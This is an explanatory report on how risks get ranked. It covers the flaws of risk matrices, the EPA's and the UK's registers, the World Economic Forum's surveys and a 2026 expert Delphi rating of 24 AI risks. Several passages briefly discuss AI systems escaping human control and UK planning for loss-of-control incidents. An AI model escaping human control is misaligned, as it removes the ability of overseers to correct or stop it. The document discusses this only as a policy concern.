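|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 | 10,000 |

A factory explosion with likelihood 3 and severity 3 has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 100 people, or 0.1 expected deaths a year. A dam collapse with likelihood 1 and severity 5 has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing 10,000, which is also 0.1 expected deaths. But multiplying the levels gives the explosion a score of 9 and the dam collapse a score of 5. A train crash with likelihood 2 and severity 3 scores 6, so it ranks above the dam collapse despite having a tenth of the expected deaths.

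The order can also depend on which end of the scale is numbered 1. The Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) reports that five of 30 oil and gas papers promoting risk matrices gave the lowest numbers to the worst levels. With that numbering, the explosion still scores 3 × 3 = 9 and the dam 5 × 1 = 5, but low scores now mean high risk, so the dam outranks the explosion.

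Adding the numbers works better than multiplying them because each level in the example is ten times the one below. With addition, the explosion and the dam both score 6, the train crash scores 5, and each extra point means ten times as many expected deaths. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* includes a matrix of this kind from the International Maritime Organization (IMO). The IMO approved its safety assessment guidelines in 2002 and has revised them several times since, according to IACS's *Proposals for increasing the visibility of Formal Safety Assessment at IMO* (2026).

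Adding levels works only if they are a fixed factor apart, which is hard to achieve when the harms differ in kind. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) describes an engineering method with a ten-point severity scale that runs from annoyances to safety failures. Nobody could show that each step on that scale is the same multiple of the one before. Averages of levels, such as the average severity ratings in the AI survey by Saeri and colleagues, need similar care. In the table above, the average of levels 1 and 5 is level 3, or 100 deaths, but the average of one death and 10,000 deaths is about 5,000.

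Adding scores also fails if the top severity level has no upper limit. On one scale in the Journal of Petroleum Technology's article, every loss above $20 million scores 6, including one of $50 billion, roughly what the Macondo oil well blowout cost BP. Suppose a company faces two risks. The first is a 15% chance of losing $50 billion, which scores 4 for likelihood and 6 for severity. The second is a 45% chance of losing $6 million, which scores 6 for likelihood and 5 for severity. The second risk ranks higher whether the company multiplies the scores (30 to 24) or adds them (11 to 10), but its expected loss is $2.7 million, compared with $7.5 billion for the first.

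Krisper proposes dropping the levels and estimating actual probabilities and amounts, with a range for each. This removes both errors, but it takes more work and often requires data that nobody has. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, notes that people defend matrices for this reason, but argues that experts would be more useful helping to build a quantitative model than choosing levels. That seems right for earthquakes, where geologists have long records, but seems harder to apply to a hazard that nobody understands well enough to model.

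### Cox's case against risk matrices

In the best-known criticism, Cox (2008) showed mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. One reason is that each cell covers a wide range of risks. If a cell covers likelihoods from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 and accidents that kill 100 to 1,000 people, the expected deaths within it range from 0.1 to 10, so hazards that differ by a factor of 100 can get the same rating.

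A matrix can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Krisper retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks rated under an American military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency level, but a one-ounce spill is negligible, so the first leak gets a medium rating and the second a high one. Yet the first leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

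Cox's most serious finding concerns hazards that become less likely as they become more severe. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) describes his example, a grid with two levels for frequency and two for severity. The grid rates a hazard low if both are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. Suppose that frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, "high" starts at 0.5, and the two figures always add up to 0.75.

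| Severity | Frequency | Risk (severity × frequency) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Medium |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |

Every hazard rated medium has a lower risk than every hazard rated low. Someone who used the ratings to pick the riskier of a medium and a low hazard would be wrong every time, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

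How much this matters depends on how often more severe hazards are also less likely. Cox accepted that matrices "can indeed be very useful" when likelihood and severity rise together, in a passage quoted by Wolters Kluwer, an information and software company. But he thought the opposite pattern might be common. Vatanpour and colleagues agree, reasoning that organisations have already worked hard to make the most severe hazards rare.

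Researchers tested for Cox's reversal, in which a smaller risk gets a higher rating, using 12 infections that Canadian patients could catch from donated blood. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81, so the conditions for the reversal were present. The infections rated low differed in risk by a factor of 1,000, but none had a higher risk than any infection rated medium. The reversal appeared only when the researchers added four invented hazards based on a curve fitted to the real ones. Two of these were rated medium with risks of 0.21 and 0.50, while a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 was rated low.

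This is only mild reassurance, because the researchers judged the severity of each infection themselves and used the same judgements for the matrix and the risk calculation, which made the two more likely to agree. They concluded that organisations should keep using matrices to inform decisions but not to make them.

Defenders of matrices mostly argue that they are practical. Talbot (2018) says that a matrix can produce clear, timely results in a workshop, though he accepts that inexperienced or biased users can get misleading ratings. He later objected that critics analyse badly designed matrices with poorly defined levels. The Ministry of Defence recommends using a matrix for rough screening early in a project, to find the hazards that need detailed analysis.

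Better design solves only part of the problem. Krisper lists Cox's conditions for a consistent matrix:

- Every hazard in the highest class is riskier than every hazard in the lowest.
- A small change in likelihood or severity never moves a hazard straight from the lowest class to the highest.
- Hazards in the same class have roughly the same risk.

For a three-by-three grid with evenly spaced levels and three ratings, only one pattern of ratings meets these conditions. It rates everything in the bottom third for likelihood as low, however severe. A 30% chance of the worst possible accident would therefore be rated low, and a safety officer could reasonably reject that rating.

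The Journal of Petroleum Technology summarises work by three researchers who found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions. Cox's proofs don't show how often real users make mistakes. A matrix with well-defined levels is probably good enough to separate very large risks from very small ones, but it is a poor guide to the order of the risks in between.

### Where one hazard ends and the next begins

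Splitting a hazard into several entries can lower its rank without reducing the risk. Suppose that falls injure 90 patients a year in a hospital and burns injure 50. Falls rank first as a single entry, but burns rank first if the list splits falls into falls from beds, on stairs and in bathrooms, with 30 injuries each. The Ministry of Defence calls this "accident splitting" and warns that it can make a risk look smaller.

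Splitting one hazard by severity can have the same effect. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) gives a weather forecasting example in which a yellow warning requires at least a 10% chance in a single severity category. A forecast with a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain produces no warning, even though the chance of at least moderate rain is 27%. A forecast with an 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse produces a yellow warning.

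Their remedy is to nest the categories, so that "moderate or worse" includes severe and extreme rain. The forecaster then has to estimate a probability for every category instead of choosing one cell. This is more work, but the weather service can check the probabilities against what happened and find out which forecasters are accurate.

Categories can also overlap. If exhaust fumes make 40 people ill and a list includes both "motor vehicles" and "air pollution", the same 40 people may count towards both entries. *Comparative Risk Projects* (Konisky, 1999) describes this problem in rankings of environmental risks by American public bodies. Some of these rankings mixed pollutants, their sources and the people exposed to them in one list. No two projects used exactly the same list of problems, so a problem could rank differently in two states because the states defined it differently.

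The usual remedy is to fix the categories before counting and keep them the same from year to year. This makes ranks comparable over time, but new hazards may not fit the old categories. It also doesn't settle which categories to use. Morgan, Florig and colleagues (2000), in *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking*, argue that defining them always involves value choices. They suggest that ranking the same risks several times with different categories could be useful, but doubt that agencies would have the money or patience to do it. A simpler check is to merge and split the top few entries and see whether the order changes.

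Even with sensible categories, rating hazards separately can hide a large total risk. If a worker faces 50 hazards, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing them in a year, every one might look acceptable, but together they amount to about 1 in 2,000. Wilkinson and David (2009) criticise the use of matrices to judge whether each risk is tolerable separately, because what matters to the worker is the combined risk from all causes. Adding up each person's risks solves this, but it requires probabilities, which a list of "low" and "medium" ratings doesn't include.

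### Unreported harm and hazards without precedent

A count of reports depends on how often people report a harm as well as how often it happens. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 medication errors a year and staff report 2% of them, while it has 100 equipment failures and staff report half. The hospital records 20 errors and 50 failures, so failures rank first even though errors are ten times as common. If a campaign then raises the reporting rate for errors to 6%, the hospital records 60 errors and they rank first, although they are no more common than before.

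A separate column for the estimated reporting rate would correct this, since 20 reports divided by 2% gives 1,000 errors. But someone has to estimate the rate by looking for unreported cases, perhaps in a sample of patient records. The result is also uncertain when the rate is low. If the true rate is between 1% and 4%, 20 reports could mean 500 to 2,000 errors. Even 500 is far more than 100, though, so a rough estimate is enough to correct the order in this case.

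A count of zero makes a hazard's expected harm zero, however severe the hazard is, as with the housing association's boiler leaks. Krisper points out that the same thing happens with levels if the scale starts at 0. On a scale from 0 to 4, an unprecedented catastrophe scores 0 × 4 = 0. Renumbering the levels from 1 to 5 raises its score to 1 × 5 = 5, the same as a constant but trivial nuisance, even though nothing new has been learned about the catastrophe.

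An interval shows the uncertainty better than a single estimate. If an accident has not happened in 30 years and its chance is the same every year, that chance could still be as high as about 10% a year (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). For an accident that would kill 10,000 people, the expected deaths could be anywhere from almost none to about 1,000 a year, which is too wide a range to give the accident a useful rank.

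It is usually better to keep such hazards in a separate tier, where experts explain how the harm could happen and what would make it more likely. However, no record exists to test their judgement against. An organisation must also decide how much of its budget to spend on that tier, and the ranking of ordinary hazards doesn't help with that decision.

### Near ties

Suppose one hazard injured 52 people last year and another injured 49. A list that prints only the ranks might put them third and fourth, without showing how close they are. If injuries occur independently and 52 and 49 are the true long-run averages, the hazard with the lower average will still injure more people in over a third of years, so the two may swap places next year by chance.

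Printing an interval beside each count solves this. With intervals of roughly 38 to 66 and 35 to 63, a reader can see that the order means little. The Ministry of Defence suggests error bars for hazards on a matrix. But intervals take up space and need explaining, and readers who want to know what to do first may ignore them.

Tiers are easier to read than a ranking. If the top tier starts at 40 injuries, both hazards belong to it and nobody has to argue about which ranks third. But if it starts at 50, the two hazards fall into different tiers, and the difference of three injuries looks more important than it did in the ranking. The consequences can be large. In a car safety scheme that Krisper describes, moving a borderline hazard down from the strictest class to the next can halve the work of developing the product.

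### The biggest hazard and the best use of money

The housing association's handrails had the highest expected harm but were the worst use of its £5,000. Similarly, if one hazard causes 100 injuries a year and another causes 40, and the same money could prevent either 5% of the first hazard's injuries or half of the second's, it is better spent on the second, where it prevents 20 injuries a year instead of five.

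Wall argues that a manager needs to know how much each option would reduce the risk and what it would cost. A matrix of likelihood and severity includes neither. The best remedy is to list each hazard's size, the share that could be prevented and the cost in separate columns, which shows the reader why a smaller hazard might come first. This takes more evidence than a count of injuries, because somebody has to estimate what would happen if the organisation acted. A column for preventability can also discourage research into large hazards that nobody yet knows how to reduce, although keeping the size visible makes these harder to forget.

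Wall adds that people can reasonably disagree about a risk even when they agree on the numbers. In his example, two managers see the same forecast of what earthquakes could cost over 20 years. A manager who treats a cost of 20 as the dividing line between gains and losses sees a significant risk, but one who sets the line above about 27.8 does not. Both managers could use the forecast, but a single published rank can't suit them both.

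### Who chooses the entries

All of these calculations start from a list of candidates, so whoever draws up the list can influence the result before scoring begins. Konisky found that the design of environmental rankings varied with the judgement of their organisers and sponsors, and that seemingly minor differences in design could greatly change the results. Publicity can also affect rankings, because ECRI counts it among its criteria and news coverage may influence the people OWASP surveys.

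People who score risks may have their own reasons to adjust the scores. The Ministry of Defence warns that experts who know how a matrix works may choose lower estimates, consciously or not, so that a risk attracts less scrutiny from managers. Someone who wants a bigger budget for the same risk has an incentive to choose higher estimates.

The publisher of a yearly list also has to give people a reason to read each new edition. If it replaces three of the ten entries each year for novelty, nine could be new after three new editions, even though every hazard causes as much harm as before.

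The best protection against these errors is to publish the candidates that narrowly missed the list, along with the reason for each choice, so that readers can separate the evidence of harm from the editorial decisions. ECRI's public brief leaves those candidates out. Including this material makes the document longer, so fewer people will read it, and companies whose products appear in it will have more to complain about.

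## What happened when institutions ranked very different risks together?

An AI risk list may have to compare a chatbot's bad medical advice with a cyberattack that kills thousands of people. ECRI's list covers only hazards in healthcare, and the software lists cover only flaws in software, so they offer little guidance for comparing risks this different. The closest precedents come from institutions that must weigh very different harms together, such as the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which deals with both cancer and damaged wetlands.

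### EPA staff rank 31 problems

In the mid-1980s the EPA's administrator asked roughly 75 of the agency's managers and specialists to compare the problems it dealt with. Their findings appeared in *Unfinished Business* (1987), an overview with four technical reports.

EPA staff divided environmental risks into 31 problems, such as pesticide residues on food, abandoned waste sites and indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground. Four groups each ranked the problems for one kind of harm: cancer, other illnesses, damage to ecosystems, and "welfare" effects such as damaged crops and buildings. The groups had usable estimates for some problems and relied on judgement for the rest. The cancer group ranked radon and workers' exposure to chemicals joint first.

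The staff kept the four rankings separate because merging them would have meant deciding how many cancers are as bad as a ruined estuary. Separate rankings can still settle some comparisons. Common outdoor air pollutants ranked fairly high for most kinds of harm, so they would stay near the top under almost any weighting. Global warming ranked high for ecosystems and welfare but not for health, so its overall place would depend on how much each kind of harm counted.

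The staff's order differed sharply from the public's, as measured by opinion polls.

| Problem | Public concern | EPA staff's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical waste disposal | High | Medium or low |
| Pesticides | Medium | High |
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | Medium | High for health |
| Indoor air pollution | Low | High for health |
| Consumer products | Low | High for health |
| Global warming | Low | High for ecosystems and welfare |

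The EPA's programmes followed public opinion more closely than they followed the staff's ranking. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, later described the same mismatch. It said hazardous waste sites received extensive attention and federal money, while indoor air pollution and pesticides received far less.

EPA staff ranked the harm that remained under existing controls, so the ranking can't show whether the agency was wasting money on waste sites. Staff noted that some risks may have been low because the agency was working on them. Suppose that waste sites would make 500 people ill each year without a clean-up programme and 20 with it, while indoor air makes 100 people ill each year and has no programme. Indoor air would rank first, but moving the whole clean-up budget to it would cause 480 more illnesses a year from waste sites and prevent at most 100 from indoor air.

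The public may also have considered factors that the staff's ranking left out, such as whether people had chosen a risk or who had imposed it on them. A family may reasonably be angrier about a company's leaking dump than about radon from the ground under their own house, even if the radon is more likely to kill them.

### The Science Advisory Board and its critics

William Reilly, the EPA's next administrator, asked its Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside scientists, to review the staff's work and compare the risks again using newer data. In *Reducing Risk* (1990), the board objected that the 31 categories reflected how the EPA had organised its programmes. The same problem of overlapping categories later affected the state rankings Konisky studied.

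The board sorted ecological problems into broad groups, with habitat loss, species extinction, ozone depletion and climate change in the highest group and oil spills and groundwater pollution in the lowest. It named four serious health problems without ranking them: outdoor air pollution, chemicals at work, indoor pollution and contaminated drinking water. It also advised the EPA to focus its efforts where they could reduce risk the most, which is closer to "most worth acting on" than to "most dangerous".

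According to the press release for the EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990), Reilly presented the report in a speech at the National Press Club and used it to start a national debate. The EPA Journal (1991) devoted an issue to whether Congress and the agency should use comparative risk to set priorities, and its editor asked, "do we know enough?"

Better data would answer only some of the objections. Ranking by national totals can put a hazard near the bottom even if nearly all the harm falls on a few hundred families beside one factory. Ranking also makes environmental problems compete for a fixed budget, when a critic might want a bigger budget or a ban on the chemical. People who wanted a cost-benefit test for all environmental rules later used *Unfinished Business* to argue their case, although the staff had not compared the costs of any remedies.

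The EPA had limited power to act on either report. GAO explained that the agency's authority came from a dozen or so laws, often with different standards and philosophies, which left it little flexibility to set priorities across them. Morgenstern (1987), in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*, also blamed political and public pressure, bureaucratic habits and poor data. Spending that did not follow the ranking is therefore weak evidence about the ranking's quality, because the same laws would have constrained the EPA even if the ranking had been perfect.

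### A method for ranking by discussion

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tried to make such rankings easier to test. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, objected that most earlier exercises had used very different categories and that nobody had checked whether the results were valid or reproducible. Fischhoff (1995), one of the team, had already outlined a general procedure in *Ranking Risks*. The method has four main steps:

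1. Experts define the risks and sort them into categories.
2. They choose the attributes that people need to compare, such as expected deaths or how well scientists understand the risk.
3. They describe every risk on a standard summary sheet, so that readers get the same kinds of information about each.
4. Members of the public or other participants study the sheets and rank the risks, both individually and in groups.

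Participants rank the risks in two ways. In the overall ranking, they put the risks in order of concern. In the attribute-based ranking, they say how much each attribute matters, and the researchers calculate an order from those weights. Comparing the two lets participants notice when their order doesn't match the values they stated.

Suppose a parent ranks sports injuries first, bus crashes second and polluted classroom air third. The parent then weights deaths at 50%, injuries at 30% and scientific uncertainty at 20%. Each risk has an invented score from 0 to 100 on each of these attributes.

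| Risk | Deaths | Injuries | Uncertainty | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus crashes | 100 | 30 | 0 | 59 |
| Polluted air | 40 | 10 | 100 | 43 |
| Sports injuries | 10 | 100 | 0 | 35 |

The calculated order puts sports injuries last. The parent might decide that their original overall ranking gave too much importance to a recent broken arm, or that the weights were wrong. Weights of 20%, 70% and 10% would reproduce the original ranking. Under this method, the parent can revise either the ranking or the weights.

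The team invented a school, Centerville Middle School, with 22 health and safety risks, and used it as the test case in four studies. Participants received a large chart that ranked all 22 risks on each attribute. Because everyone worked from the same facts, the researchers could compare the groups' judgements.

In one study, 218 risk managers ranked the school's risks. The overall rankings were reasonably consistent with the attribute-based rankings, both for individuals and for groups. Different people and groups also produced similar rankings, and participants reported high satisfaction with the group discussions and the results. The evidence of agreement is weaker for ECRI's list because ECRI has not published a comparison between two panels. But agreement doesn't show that the rankings were right, since both methods would reproduce an error in a summary sheet, such as a wrong number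 of deaths.

Participants often agreed on the order even though they disagreed about how much each attribute mattered. That can happen when the risks that rank high on one attribute also rank high on the others. If the risk that kills the most students also injures the most, it comes first whether a participant cares more about deaths or injuries. Agreement would probably be harder on AI, where the common harms tend to be mild and the most serious have not happened.

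The US Department of Homeland Security later adapted the method for a wider range of harms. *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* describes its comparison of threats that cross the border, including terrorism, illegal drugs, counterfeit goods, diseases and invasive pests. The department sought a consensus on which threats stood out. This goal is more modest than a complete ranking, and more realistic when nobody has agreed how to weigh counterfeit goods against deaths.

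### The Global Risks Report before COVID-19

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) is based on a survey of business leaders, officials, academics and others in the Forum's network. The Forum collected 1,564 responses between August and September 2025 and used 1,302 of them. Respondents picked the risk, from a list of 33, that they thought most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. About 1,100 people also rated the severity of each risk from 1 to 7 over two years and over ten years, and the Forum ranked the risks by their average rating.

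The survey records what well-connected people worry about. Respondents don't receive summary sheets, and an economist's rating of a pandemic counts as much as an epidemiologist's.

Critics often cite the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2020* (2020), which came out just before the COVID-19 pandemic. Respondents rated 30 risks for likelihood and impact on scales from 1 to 5. Infectious diseases ranked tenth for impact and were not in the top ten for likelihood. Knutson (2020), in *The World Economic Forum on Pandemic Alert*, notes that the Forum released the report on 15 January, eight days before the lockdown in Wuhan, without mentioning COVID-19.

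One pandemic is poor evidence that the likelihood rank was wrong, even though the ranking looks bad in hindsight. The definition of a global risk covered the next ten years. If a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 had a 2% chance of starting in any given year, the chance over ten years would be about 18%. Ten other risks could easily have been more likely than that, and the pandemic could still have arrived the next month.

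A fair test would check, over many editions, whether the risks ranked near the top occurred more often than those near the bottom. This would be hard, because the Forum published average ratings, not probabilities, and somebody would have to decide what counts as an occurrence of "global governance failure". The pandemic is better evidence about the impact ranking, since it showed directly how much damage an infectious disease could do. But it doesn't show how bad the nine risks ranked above infectious disease would have been.

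The World Economic Forum had also warned about pandemics in the text of its reports. In the 2020 edition's chapter on health systems, it reported that no country was fully prepared for an epidemic or pandemic. *The Global Risks Report 2021* lists earlier warnings about drug-resistant infections, Ebola and biological threats. A reader who looked only at the top ten risks by likelihood would have missed these warnings.

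The ranks seem to follow recent events. StrategicRisk's *The COVID-19 pandemic shows we must reduce our blind spots to risk* says that infectious disease reached the top five only once, ranking second for impact in 2015, just after an Ebola epidemic. The Forum's chart also shows "pandemics" among the top five for impact in 2007 and 2008, so this count depends on how the category is named. In 2021, infectious diseases rose from tenth to first for impact, according to Down To Earth's *Infectious diseases bigger global threat than climate change*. The 2026 edition ranks them 27th over a two-year horizon. The world may be better prepared now, but respondents may also have moved on to other worries.

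### AI in eighth, thirtieth and fifth place

The latest edition gives AI three very different ranks.

| Risk | Most likely crisis in 2026 | Severity over two years | Severity over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoeconomic confrontation | 1 | 1 | 19 |
| Extreme weather events | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 8 | 30 | 5 |

The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents see AI's dangers as distant, or as part of other risks such as misinformation and war. The first explanation is consistent with AI's rise from 30th to fifth, but not with its eighth place for 2026.

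The more likely reason is that the Forum calculates the two ranks differently. For 2026, each respondent had one vote, and 4% of them, or about 52 people, chose AI. The two-year rank uses everyone's average rating. AI could easily rank high on votes and low on the average if 4% of respondents were extremely worried about it and most of the others thought it would do little harm before 2028. A newspaper could therefore truthfully report that global leaders rank AI eighth, using the 2026 votes, or almost last, using the two-year average.

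The survey closed in September 2025, so the ranks don't reflect anything AI systems did in 2026. Respondents may also have interpreted "adverse outcomes" differently. Some could have rated an entry with job losses in mind and others with human extinction in mind, and the average doesn't show this difference.

### The UK's worst-case scenarios

British officials plan for emergencies using the National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment. They place each risk on a matrix of likelihood and impact, which has the usual limitations of such grids, but they don't number the risks from first to last.

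Officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each hazard so that they can compare hazards as different as floods and terrorist attacks. The Cabinet Office stresses that these scenarios are not predictions. They are useful because they give a hospital specific conditions to prepare for, such as a particular number of casualties and three days without power, rather than flooding in general.

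The choice of scenario also determines where a risk appears on the matrix. Suppose that floods have a 20% chance of killing at least ten people in the next five years, a 2% chance of killing at least 100, and a 0.2% chance of killing at least 1,000. Officials could truthfully show floods as likely and mild or as unlikely and severe. If heatwaves had the same chances but another department chose a worse scenario for them, the two equal hazards would appear in different places.

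COVID-19 exposed another weakness in the register, which had correctly identified a pandemic as one of the gravest risks but had not given planners the right disease to prepare for. The 2017 edition gave pandemic influenza the highest impact rating, with up to 750,000 deaths, while a separate entry for new infectious diseases had a scenario of up to 100 deaths. COVID-19 was a new disease that spread like influenza, and it killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. The country's official inquiry concluded in 2024 that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic and had relied too much on a single scenario.

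In 2021 a House of Lords committee criticised the UK government for secrecy, for looking only two years ahead, and for paying too little attention to how one emergency can cause another. In partial response, the government assessed accidents and natural hazards over five years for its *National Risk Register 2023* (2023), but kept two years for deliberate attacks. It also published more of the classified material. Under the method described in the government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), outside experts challenge the assessments. The UK government (2026) now says it updates its assessments as risks change. These changes should catch some errors sooner, but officials still have to choose the scenarios.

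The UK government published its *National Risk Register 2026* in July 2026. Officials added seven risks, including cyberattacks on water supplies, data infrastructure and police systems, and removed one, the disruption of Russian gas supplies, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026). BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* reports that the total rose from 89 to 95 and that a pandemic and the loss of drinking water have the most severe ratings.

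### Is AI an emergency or a trend?

The Cabinet Office links the new cyber risks to rapid progress in AI, but its announcement doesn't mention a separate AI entry. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Jarvis (2026), then a Cabinet Office minister, replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the 2025 register treated AI as a chronic risk. The government describes such risks separately in its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which covers 26 long-term problems in seven groups.

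Listing AI separately from the matrix of sudden emergencies makes sense for gradual changes. Nobody can assign a five-year probability to AI as a whole, and a slow loss of jobs doesn't fit a matrix designed for floods and explosions. The separation works less well for an AI system that escapes human control, which could become an emergency within hours. An official who looked only at the matrix might not plan for it.

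The government began to plan for a sudden AI emergency in October, although its minister had classed AI as a chronic risk eight months earlier. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), officials are working out how to respond to major incidents involving AI agents, which could spread faster and more widely than the incidents governments usually handle. They are also considering how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses, and whether a cybersecurity bill should cover loss of control.

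### Comparing unlike harms and moving money

Expected harm lets people compare unlike risks, but it can make them too confident in the ranking. Suppose 10,000 patients each lose two days of health in a year because of bad advice from chatbots, or 20,000 days in total. Suppose an AI-assisted attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 50,000 people, who would each lose 15,000 days of life. The expected loss from the attack is 75,000 days a year, so it ranks first. If the chance is really 1 in 100,000, the expected loss falls to 7,500 days and the bad advice ranks first. Researchers could check the figure for bad advice by following patients, but they could not determine from any record which chance of attack is right.

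The EPA staff's approach of ranking different kinds of risk separately suits this problem better. If common injuries and possible catastrophes had separate lists, evidence about patients would improve the first list without being treated as settling the second, though somebody would still have to divide the money between them.

Funding has not reliably matched the rankings in any of these cases. The UK government had rated a pandemic among its gravest risks for years before COVID-19, yet the inquiry found the country badly prepared. The Cabinet Office now reports about £1 billion for health protection under a new pandemic strategy and £1.83 billion for a network of biosecurity centres. This funding came after COVID-19, so the pandemic probably did more than the rating to prompt it.

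The register may still have helped officials decide what to buy once ministers were willing to pay. A researcher could measure its influence by comparing budgets before and after officials changed a risk's rating in a year without a related disaster. The Forum's survey would be harder to test this way because the Forum has no national budget. At the EPA, the people who ranked the problems had views on which ones deserved more attention, but laws passed by Congress determined where much of the money went.

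## How did 272 experts rank AI risks, and how firm is the order?

In June 2026 Saeri and colleagues, from MIT and the University of Queensland, published a study in which 272 specialists rated 24 AI risks. It covers AI in more detail than the World Economic Forum's survey, which has only one or two entries on AI among its 33 global risks and so doesn't help a laboratory choose between working on fraud and working on cyberattacks. Three of the 24 risks rank near the top however you sort the answers: AI systems with dangerous capabilities, AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, and the concentration of power. The exact order is much less reliable, because only 0.05 points on a five-point scale separate first place from fifth.

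### Where the 24 risks came from

The 24 risks are the categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database of AI risks that other people have described. According to MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, the researchers retrieved more than 17,000 records for the first version and found 43 documents that classify AI risks. For *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), Slattery, Saeri and colleagues searched academic databases, asked the documents' authors to suggest more, and followed citations in both directions. They copied each risk into the database with a quotation and page number.

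Slattery, Saeri and colleagues sorted the risks by taking the existing classification that fitted best and trying to place every risk in it. Whenever a risk didn't fit, they changed the categories and tried again. They ended up with seven broad domains divided into 24 categories. The journal version, *The AI risk repository* (2026), draws on 74 source documents, up from 43.

The number of entries in a repository category reflects how often people have written about that risk, not how much harm it does. In the March 2025 data, AI systems that fail to work reliably accounted for 9% of the entries, the largest share. Competitive dynamics, in which companies or countries release unsafe systems because they are racing one another, accounted for 1%. Yet the experts in the later study rated competitive dynamics among the most severe risks.

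Combining so many documents makes it less likely that the list omits something important. The average document covered eight of the 24 categories, and none covered them all. But the repository could not include a danger that nobody had yet written about.

### Three rounds, with different raters for each risk

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, a survey in several anonymous rounds in which experts see one another's answers and may revise their own. They invited 826 people from their own database of specialists and from participants' nominations, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. They also approached professional networks and published a form on which people could nominate themselves. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research or policy. They came from 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe or North America. Only nine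 said they worked for a frontier AI company, one that develops the most advanced models.

In September 2025 the experts gave their first ratings and, if they wished, their reasons. In October they saw charts of everyone's ratings and anonymous comments, and could change their answers. They repeated this in November, and 214 of the 272 completed all three rounds. The form already contained each person's earlier answers, so anyone in a hurry could leave them unchanged.

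Experts rated the severity of only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters varied, from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Each risk was rated by knowledgeable people, but the ranking compares the opinions of different groups. If people who study AI's environmental effects are more pessimistic by temperament than people who study its software failures, environmental harm will rank higher for that reason alone.

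### What counted as a catastrophe

For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030. The study defined the levels for ten kinds of harm, including these three.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
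| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

The levels don't weigh deaths against money consistently. The catastrophic level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which works out to $100,000 per death. The severe level ends at a million deaths or $10 billion, which is $10,000 per death. If the severe level starts at 100 deaths, its lower limit works out to $1 million per death.

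The financial threshold for a catastrophe, $100 billion, is also fairly easy to reach. Over five years, that is $20 billion a year, and one participant wrote that AI-assisted scams already cost more. Another calculated that a million software engineers on $100,000 each losing a year's work would count as a "catastrophic" loss, even if AI made society better off overall.

A 20% chance of catastrophe in this study could therefore mostly reflect fraud or lost wages rather than a million deaths, and the survey didn't ask experts to divide the probability among kinds of harm. This weakens a comparison in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), where Neil Thompson, one of the study's authors, says that the nuclear and aviation industries would treat a 10% risk as intolerable. They would certainly treat a 10% chance of a million deaths that way,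 but it is less clear that they would do the same for a large financial loss spread across the world economy.

Saeri and colleagues accept that the thresholds may not be equivalent. They tested the scale on six experts, who thought aloud while completing the survey, and raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already exceeded the lower figure. A participant pointed out that this left no level for a loss of $50 billion. The researchers say that agreeing on a better scale would require a separate Delphi study.

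The scale also can't measure harm to AI systems themselves, if any can suffer. The experts gave AI welfare low ratings, but Saeri and colleagues warn against concluding that the experts think it unimportant, because the survey was designed mainly around effects on people and institutions.

### The top five

The experts rated each risk under two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments continue their existing practices and add no measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

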